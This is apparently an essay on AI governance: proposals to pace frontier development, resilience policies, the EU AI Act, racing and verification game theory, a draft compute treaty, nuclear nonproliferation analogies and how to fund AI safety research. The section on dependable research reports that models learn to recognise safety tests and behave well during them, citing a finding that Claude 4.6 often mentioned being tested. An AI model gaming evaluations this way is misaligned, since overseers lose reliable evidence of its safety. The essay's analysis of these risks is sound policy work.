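Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

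Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises most of the plan. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. An agency would also block models that became more capable without matching improvements in safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that states could still go further in most areas.

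The newest part concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and the agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh notes that the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

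The plan's best feature is that it directly addresses the problem of private learning. Evaluators inside the companies would see much of what developers see, so the regulator would no longer have to rely on assurances. The rule against more capable models without better safeguards is also stricter than it sounds, because it would work as a hard limit that moves, like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for a regulator that learns. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed similar limits on capability, which would rise only as developers proved their safeguards, but Parekh points out that their proposal gave the government no role in enforcing those limits.

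Häggström (2026) argues for a hard limit in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that if today's systems are six model generations away from one that nobody can stop, waits of 14 days would add only 84 days in total. On the same assumption, the legal waits Amodei recommends would add 12 to 18 months.

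In his calculation, the delay is only a postponement, whereas Amodei hopes people will use the time to find and fix problems. Slowing down helps if tests reveal the danger before a model becomes impossible to stop, and the disagreement is about whether they would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. The criticism is fair, because each test that finds nothing could also feed the weak optimism that a limit is meant to stop.

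The 14-day wait also shows how little a company might do on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects the shortfall from the recommended 60 to 90 days with investors' pressure to keep up with competitors. A law would bind those competitors too, so the weakness of a voluntary wait isn't a good reason to reject a mandatory one.

### Resilience instead of restriction

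In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and keep functioning. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and help for defenders, such as software developers, in adopting AI.

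They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become increasingly draconian. Restrictions would also leave many products dependent on a few models, like the thousand hospitals with one supplier. They cite the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s because so many ran the same software. A society that relied on restrictions would also neglect its other defences, leaving it exposed if one of the few permitted models leaked or malfunctioned.

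Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can justify a ban. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, because nobody has similar past events or a precise model to calculate it from. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The obvious objection to relying on resilience is that early warnings and backup systems can reduce the harm from a cyberattack but can't help people recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures they favour, such as encouraging the release of open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

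A supporter of a limit could add that the argument about a few dominant models applies mainly to licences for chosen companies. If nobody may build a general agent, no privileged group controls one, and many suppliers could still offer bounded tools. Whether governments could enforce such a rule is a separate problem.

Both sides call their proposals robust, but they guard against different mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do little harm if fears of superintelligence prove wrong, while Koh and Sanguanmoo want a rule that does well even if the developer's confidence is misplaced. A government that took both concerns seriously could adopt most of the resilience measures immediately, since they would help under either view, and limit the debate to open models and bans.

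### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law that tightens by degrees. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the safety components of medical devices. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, while most other systems face few duties or none.

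General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause development at the same threshold.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The amendment also banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that this ban had begun to apply.

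The strongest argument for the tiers is that they focus scrutiny where ordinary harm is greatest. A spam filter doesn't need as much scrutiny as a hiring system. Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar case for treating sectors differently. Narayanan and Kapoor object that risk varies more within a sector than between sectors, since an insurance company's software may decide claims or merely read scanned forms. The Act partly addresses this by exempting some narrow procedural tasks, but regulators still have to decide which tasks qualify.

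A supporter of hard limits could point out that the ban on fake nudes took effect about four months after the amendment, while the first group of high-risk duties were delayed by 16 months. This is weak evidence that bans work better, because few people defend the banned apps, while the high-risk duties affect thousands of legitimate products. But it shows that detailed rules can fall behind the technology they regulate.

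The more important objection is that the tiers depend mainly on a system's intended use. This works for a bounded tool, whose use hardly changes. A general agent might sort job applications in the morning and write software in the afternoon, and the worst thing it could do may be unrelated to either task. The extra duties for the largest models are meant to cover that danger. They require developers to assess and reduce it, but they don't set a level of ability at which developers must stop.

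## Does promoting tools make restraint on general agents harder to keep?

Promoting one side of an AI barbell can unintentionally strengthen the other, because the same companies often build both bounded tools and general agents, using the same chips and staff. No single person or government sets the balance between the two. In a financial barbell, the investor decides how much to put into each side, and holding Treasury bills doesn't enlarge the speculative bet.

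### What the two sides share

The simplest way that promoting tools makes restraint harder is by giving companies more money to spend on general models. Suppose a company spends a fifth of its revenue on developing them. If a government programme to spread AI tools raises that revenue from $5 billion to $15 billion, the budget for general models rises from $1 billion to $3 billion without anyone deciding to take more risk. Ordinary products can pay for very ambitious AI. Alibaba, for example, earns most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). This example doesn't show how much of the money for general models comes from AI tools in particular.

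The same chips can also be used for both narrow tools and general agents. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A cluster that a company bought to run its customers' tools could train a general model when demand is low, if the connections between its chips are fast enough.

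Ideas spread even more easily. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from 2017 research on machine translation, a bounded task. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once.

Tools that write code are the most direct link, because AI research consists largely of writing and testing code. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that some large technology companies said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. A year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become faster, as we would expect if such tools speed up research. But these coding assistants use general-purpose models. Software that reads scans doesn't help anyone train a language model, so how strong the link is depends on which tools a government promotes.

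In the short run, sharing engineers and chips between tools and agents can help restraint. Engineers who work on scan software aren't improving agents, and chips that are serving customers aren't training models. Skilled people are particularly scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and they quote the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Over several years, though, strong demand for tools leads companies to make more chips and train more engineers.

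### Why neither side wants to hold back alone

These links would matter less if one government could forbid general agents everywhere. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the choice between racing to superintelligence and holding back as a trust dilemma. The payoffs are below, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
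| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back alone. So mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that China will do the same. The threshold is so low because racing alone is worth only 2, on the assumption that the country that does so would still risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Someone who expects the winner to control its superintelligence would choose a higher value. At 9, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

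Promoting tools changes two of the payoffs. A country with plenty of chips and AI engineers can race faster, so racing alone becomes more attractive. But good tools make a country richer and better defended, so it loses less by holding back alone. If the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 0.5 while racing alone pays 9, the required chance falls from 50 to 33 percent. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

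Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, built a more detailed model in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations:

- Both countries fear catastrophe enough to pause without needing to trust each other.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will exploit it.
- The leader pauses, and the country behind races to overtake it.

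The result depends mainly on how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a joint pause now but that the room is growing, and they cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence of rising concern. This evidence is indirect, because the model depends on what governments believe.

Governments may also be wrong about each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Alibaba's plan is some evidence against this, though it isn't government policy.

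### What verification changes

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will build it. If inspections convinced them that the chance of China building it was only 5 percent, they would hold back, even though their opinion of the technology had not changed.

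Inspections can help even when racing alone is very tempting. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 to a country and mutual restraint is worth 10, so that each country would race whatever the other did. Suppose also that inspectors catch half of all violations early enough for the other country to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on a country that holds back is then worth 6.5 on average, less than mutual restraint.

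| Payoff from racing alone | Inspections | Chance of the rival holding back that justifies doing the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | More than 11% |
| 9 | None | More than 50% |
| 12 | None | No chance is high enough |
| 12 | Half of violations caught in time | More than 12.5% |

Detecting a forbidden training run early matters as much as detecting it at all, because finding it after someone has copied the finished model provides what Daley calls "information, not a warning".

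Inspections also reveal secrets. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same difficulty with AI, since an inspector who checks the size of a training run may learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Countries will therefore restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads opponents of the agreement to demand more access.

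A boom in narrow tools could make restraint on general agents harder to verify. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, and when the technology is not widely used in the economy and the armed forces. It presents control of AI in general as unlikely to work, but control of superintelligence as more promising, because superintelligence looks different from most civilian AI and cannot become part of the economy until somebody builds it. General agents are a harder case because companies already sell them. If more tools run on the same clusters as agents, inspectors will see more activity unrelated to the agreement.

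Some researchers would accept much more disclosure. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, wants the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. One of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios in *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. That openness would make cheating harder to hide, but would also give away many of the secrets Daley expects countries to protect.

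Restraint could also rely on threats instead of trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries can threaten sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. But if narrow tools and general models share chips, an attack on a data centre that trains a general model could also shut down the software that hospitals use to read scans.

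### How the draft treaty would check compliance

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. To enforce this limit, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it to a declared site within 120 days, though private owners could keep their chips. Inspectors would then monitor how the chips were used with cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slower cables could let a cluster serve customers but not train new models. If inspectors still couldn't be sure how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off.

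American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each of these inspections, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would also keep watching the other with satellites and other intelligence, and the draft forbids them to obstruct this monitoring.

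Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secure monitoring devices inside the chips may take two to five years to develop. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how hard it would be to check that people weren't using existing models for forbidden research, and that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The draft also accepts some risk to keep tools available. If countries destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, anyone who broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. Because the draft lets people keep the chips for existing AI services, a violator could move much faster. Scher and colleagues think good monitoring makes this risk worth taking.

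### A limit that weakens every year

Monitoring chips would not be enough on its own, because the computation needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 243-fold (3⁵) in five years. The table shows what would happen if the trend continued and chips didn't improve.

| Years from now | Operations needed for what takes 10²⁴ today | Time on 16 H100 chips | Chips that could do the work of 100,000 today |
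|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 33,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 3,700 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 410 |

After a little over four years, a run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²², and nobody would have to report it. Finding the chips would also become harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that a cluster of fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

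The treaty's technical body could lower the limits to keep up. Its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would have to agree to any extension. Together, the two countries would come closest to the single investor who rebalances a barbell portfolio. But after five years, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about a fifteenth of one chip to have the same effect, and governments would be monitoring home computers. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this.

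The threefold trend comes from years of open research and enormous experiment budgets. A treaty that limited both would probably slow the trend, but it couldn't rule out a sudden advance. The draft permits and encourages research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. In 2017, an official could reasonably have put a paper on machine translation in that category. A government that funds far more research on tools should expect some of it to help general models in unforeseen ways.

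### Does civilian nuclear energy spread the bomb?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, combines promotion and restraint in a similar way. It bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but guarantees their right to civilian nuclear energy. Researchers disagree about whether the energy guarantee has undermined the weapons ban.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that sharing civilian nuclear technology has contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. He collected more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 under which countries shared civilian nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. In statistical tests, countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. Case studies of India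 and Pakistan supported these results.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors instead of agreements and reached the opposite conclusion. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons a year later. The last column below is calculated from his percentages and the number of cases behind each.

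| Situation | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|
| No reactor operating | 0.25% | 14 |
| Reactor operating | 0.17% | 1 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |

The bottom two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. Miller therefore ran nine regressions, using three measures of nuclear energy with different sets of controls for wealth, industry and politics. Seven associated nuclear energy with a lower chance of pursuing weapons, but the effect was not distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. When he counted reactors under construction and controlled for wealth and industry, nuclear energy was associated with 40 percent higher odds of pursuing weapons, and industrial capacity with odds about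 seven times as high.

The data include only 15 weapons programmes, so these tests could miss a real effect. Miller acknowledges this but replies that most of his estimates are small and negative, which the conventional view does not predict.

He offers two explanations. A nuclear energy programme attracts inspectors and spies, and it makes a country dependent on foreign fuel and equipment that sanctions could cut off. A government that wants a bomb may do better to work in secret without an energy programme. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, partly because it expected Iraq to start with a power reactor, but Iraq was acquiring the technology to enrich uranium, largely unnoticed.

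The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Perhaps spreading nuclear knowledge raises the risk, while a working power industry brings enough scrutiny and dependence to offset it.

If AI is similar, tools that depend on outside suppliers could support restraint. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The draft treaty relies on this concentration of supply to deny AI chips to non-members, while members can buy them and use them under supervision. A country whose hospitals and factories relied on AI tools would have a lot to lose by leaving the treaty.

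But this leverage is weaker for AI. A reactor needs fresh fuel, whereas chips keep working for several years and anyone can copy a model. Uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can look for the enrichment equipment. A tool that runs on a general-purpose model may need only new permissions to become an agent. Nuclear inspectors monitor a little over 700 declared sites, while AI tools could run in almost every office. Companies that sell general agents also make money from them, whereas an electricity company makes no money from nuclear weapons.

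Restraint on general agents would also have to meet a stricter standard than nuclear nonproliferation has. The think tank CNAS (2026) judges that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful, though it sees new reasons to doubt that this will last. Those efforts still did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring the bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence built outside their proposed agreement could be as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war.

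### Could tools reduce the demand for agents?

Tools might also make restraint easier by giving people less reason to want general agents. Whether this works depends on how much agents add to tools. Suppose a general agent alone is worth 100 a year to a hospital, and a set of tools alone is worth 80. If the agent and the tools do much the same work, having both might be worth 110, so a hospital with the tools would pay at most 30 for the agent. But if the agent is especially good at operating the tools, having both might be worth 200. The hospital would then pay up to 120 for the agent, more than the 100 it would pay without the tools.

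Narrow tools can probably replace general agents in routine work such as reading scans. In research, they seem to make agents more useful. OpenAI's general models, for instance, designed proteins with help from specialised ones. Tools may therefore reduce demand for agents among hospitals and offices but increase it among scientists.

The evidence on public opinion is encouraging for restraint, but it doesn't show much about how promoting tools would affect that opinion. Roussel and colleagues report polling in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. People held this view without being offered a programme of tools in return. Good experiences with tools could strengthen it by making agents seem unnecessary, or weaken it by making AI in general seem safe.

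Companies' interests are easier to predict. Miller cites the argument that people who run successful nuclear power industries want good relations with foreign suppliers and regulators, and so tend to cooperate with limits on weapons. A company that sells only scan-reading software would have a similar reason to support limits on general agents, which might otherwise replace its product, but a company that sells both tools and agents has a strong reason to oppose those limits.

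A government that wants narrow tools without strengthening general agents could therefore buy from specialised companies, and run the tools on clusters whose connections are too slow for large training runs. It would sometimes have to turn down a better or cheaper product from a leading AI laboratory. Turning down such products will become harder as general models overtake narrow ones in more fields.

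## Should AI safety research be funded as a barbell?

Funders could also use a barbell to divide money among AI safety projects. Most of the budget would go to dependable work with a near-term use, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and monitoring agents. Most of the rest would go to many speculative projects, most of which would probably fail, such as developing a mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals. Little would go to anything in between. The large funders of AI safety don't seem to describe their work as a barbell, so the label is again an interpretation.

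### Does research have a fragile middle?

The middle would be projects with a fair chance of producing a moderately useful result in a few years, such as adapting a method for detecting deception in today's models so that it also works on the next generation.

Investors who follow Taleb avoid medium-risk investments because these may carry a hidden risk of large losses. When a research project fails, the loss is usually the grant and a few years of people's time, and the funder knows both in advance. Nobody seems to have shown that moderately ambitious safety projects carry a greater hidden risk of large losses than other research.

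A better argument against funding the middle is that moderate projects produce too little value. If a few breakthroughs produce most of the value of research, a funder might do more good by moving money from moderate projects to long shots. But this is a claim about average returns, and Taleb's reason for avoiding the middle was supposed to hold even when average returns can't be estimated reliably.

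### Taleb's case for many small trials

Taleb (2012), in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, defends the bold side of research funding. He argues that trial and error works when successes can be large and errors are "small or harmless", and when researchers can keep the good results and discard the rest. If x is the value of a result, someone who can discard bad results receives max(x, 0). On average, this is at least as good as having to accept whatever happens:

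E[max(x, 0)] ≥ E[x].

Suppose an experiment is equally likely to improve a safety method by 10 points or worsen it by 10. The average change is zero, but researchers who can go back to the old version gain 5 points on average. If the possible change is 20 points in either direction, they gain 10 on average. Greater uncertainty helps them as long as they can discard failures without losing anything.

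Taleb's example is the first antimicrobial drugs, which followed hundreds of trials in the 1920s. Gerhard Domagk and others tried dyes with little understanding of the biology. Taleb recommends dividing a budget equally among as many projects as possible, because one trial in 1,000 may produce half the total benefit and nobody knows which one. He would also keep plans short, support people rather than detailed proposals, and pay researchers to report negative results.

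He answers the objection that long shots cost too much by arguing that research differs from financial options. The seller of an option sets a price that limits the buyer's profit, whereas a research project can succeed without anyone else losing money.

The benefit of many trials depends on how they are related. Suppose a funder supports 20 projects, each with a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough. If they are independent, the chance of at least one breakthrough is

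1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46 percent.

If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one breakthrough is only 3 percent. The average number of breakthroughs is 0.6 in both cases, just as sharing one model left the average number of hospital failures unchanged.

Taleb goes further and claims that many small trials have a higher expected return than one large one. That depends on how much a small grant can achieve. Suppose a $10 million project has a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough because it can afford to train its own models, while a $500,000 project has a 0.1 percent chance. Twenty small projects would cost the same as the large one but have only about a 2 percent chance of producing a breakthrough.

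### Hits and flops in biomedical research

AI safety is too young to show whether funders get more breakthroughs by tolerating failure, but biomedical research offers some evidence. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still depended largely on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

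The NIH funds defined projects and judges failure harshly when deciding on renewals. The Hughes institute funds people, typically for five years with at least one renewal, and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment receive two more years of support while they look for other funding.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a Hughes appointment led scientists to publish 39 percent more papers, and 96 percent more papers among the most-cited 1 percent. They also estimated a 35 percent increase in flops, meaning papers that ranked lower in citations than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper. The researchers interpret the increase in flops as a sign that the scientists took more risks. But flops rose about as much as total output, so part of the increase may reflect more publishing.

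The 96 percent figure probably overstates what the funding achieved. Scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the Hughes scientists had larger research budgets. According to Nintil, a blog on science and its funding, the Hughes scientists already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the other group before their appointment, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. The blog also questions whether statistical adjustment can make such different groups comparable, and whether results for a small elite would hold in a larger programme.

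The comparison somewhat supports the bold side of a barbell but offers little evidence about the middle. Total output rose, so the scientists don't seem to have given up ordinary work to pursue breakthroughs. Citations are also an imperfect measure of AI safety research, where a widely cited method may still fail on a dangerous model.

The long Hughes appointments seem to conflict with Taleb's preference for short plans. He argues that five one-year options are worth more than a single five-year option. Nintil describes a 2015 model that supports him, where funders get the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. But researchers who expect to be stopped early may never propose a project that takes years to show results. The Hughes programme avoids this problem by letting scientists abandon an idea quickly without losing their funding.

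The geneticist Mario Capecchi had no such protection. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the projects in his application and advised him to drop the third, on altering specific genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. If it had failed, he would have lost his NIH funding and might have lost his laboratory, while the agency would have lost no more than the grant.

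### Spreading bets across assumptions

Speculative projects can look different and still depend on the same assumption. Suppose 20 projects can work only if future AI resembles today's models, which has a 30 percent chance of being true, and each project then has a 10 percent chance of success. Each project has a 3 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one breakthrough is 26 percent, compared with 46 percent if the projects were independent. Adding more projects that depend on the same assumption could never raise it above 30 percent.

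The funder would do better to replace ten of them with projects that work only if future AI is different. If each replacement also has a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough overall, the chance of at least one rises to 44 percent.

| How the 20 projects are related | Chance of at least one breakthrough |
|---|---|
| All independent | 46% |
| Ten need the assumption to be true, ten need it to be false | 44% |
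| All need the assumption to be true | 26% |
| Four groups of five, with each group succeeding or failing together | 11% |
| All succeed or fail together | 3% |

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna recommends this kind of diversification. She observes that people who expect future AI to resemble current systems tend to test current systems, while those who expect something different tend to work on theory. Researchers also disagree about whether to specify rules directly or have AI learn them from human feedback, and whether a system made of separate parts would be easier to keep safe.

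She thinks a project is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions, so she would support controversial theoretical work that nobody else is doing. One of the assumptions she lists as neglected is that future AI will be moderately similar to current AI. She also suggests that funders could screen proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery.

Her examples show why such breadth is useful. They include game-playing systems and agents that learn from rewards, but not the language models that most general agents now run on.

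A barbell funder could support a long shot that assumes medium similarity, because a project with an intermediate assumption can still be high-risk. But a funder following Krakovna's approach would also support a moderately promising project if it covered a neglected assumption, while a strict barbell funder would reject it. Her advice seems better, because a funder can accept the case for many different long shots without turning down good projects in the middle.

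### How funders divide the money now

Researchers broadly agree on which areas need work. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong et al., 2025) sorted technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. A 2026 update, with contributions from more than 100 experts from 13 countries, added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

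Many of the priorities, such as harder tests of hacking ability, faster repair of security flaws and better monitoring of agents, can be expected to produce useful results. Others may be unsolvable. For example, nobody yet knows how to remove dangerous knowledge from a downloadable model so that users can't restore it. The priorities don't have assigned budget shares.

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent most of its technical safety money on evaluation in 2024. An analysis of $28 million in grants from that year found that 68 percent went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki, an automatically checked reference site. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since expanded a great deal.

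Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists spending by 13 funders. These figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. The table includes four of the funders, with a rough judgement of where their work belongs.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion, including other catastrophic risks | Both dependable and speculative |
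| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Mostly dependable, including cyber and biological defence |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Mixed, from preventing misuse to AI welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mixed, with 115 grants in its main 2026 round |

The OpenAI Foundation describes its AI resilience programme as support for "practical technical solutions". By 1 November, it had not published a list of the grants.

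Coefficient Giving has made at least one speculative bet far larger than Taleb's rule would suggest, a $160 million grant to Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a plan to use AI to help develop theories of alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. Resolution argues that the best models can now make real progress on this kind of theory, where researchers have more ways to check whether a result is right. The same money could have funded 160 projects at $1 million each, but those projects might not have been able to afford as much computing power.

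Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood studies how to prevent harm from models that may be working against their users, and its chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. This work is useful now and may also matter for much more capable models, so it does not clearly belong at either end of a strict barbell.

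The UK's Alignment Project is closer to Taleb's advice. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, with total funding of £27 million. The projects draw on fields from mathematics to cognitive science. One applies economic theories of incentives to AI systems, and another tries to make training outcomes more predictable. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

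### A middle project that AI progress overtook

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has a programme with something like both ends of a barbell. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, one part makes long-term bets on mathematical tools for proving that software and control systems are safe, and the other applies current methods to real problems, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million.

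ARIA had also planned to spend £18 million on fine-tuning AI models to use its tools. This was close to a middle project, since it would have adapted existing technology for use within a few years. But general models improved faster than ARIA expected. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the abilities he wanted would probably arrive without ARIA's help. The agency stopped selecting teams for this work and moved the money to the tools.

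This is some evidence that middle projects are vulnerable, because AI companies may solve the same problem before a project finishes. ARIA noticed in time to use the money elsewhere, so it isn't evidence of a hidden catastrophic loss. Rapid progress also led ARIA to cancel a planned second round of work at the practical end of the programme, on physical systems such as energy grids.

### When dependable research isn't safe

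A bad safety test can do more harm than a failed theory because developers can use test results immediately. This makes testing a riskier choice for the safe end of a funding barbell than it may seem. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 2.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only 20 percent, and the chance rises to 8.2 percent. A developer who still believes the chance is 2.2 percent may release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

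Some models already recognise tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

The large hidden losses that make the middle of a barbell fragile may therefore be more common in dependable safety work than in moderately ambitious research. Funders can reduce them by paying other people to try to defeat the tests. ARIA does something similar for security software by having one group of teams build and verify components while another tries to break them.

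### Losses larger than the grant

A speculative project can also do more harm than wasting its grant if it makes AI more dangerous. ARIA plans to release its mathematical tools freely, and expects AI companies to use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win" because better models would make the tools more useful. That may be right, but the same training could also make general agents more capable, and so more dangerous.

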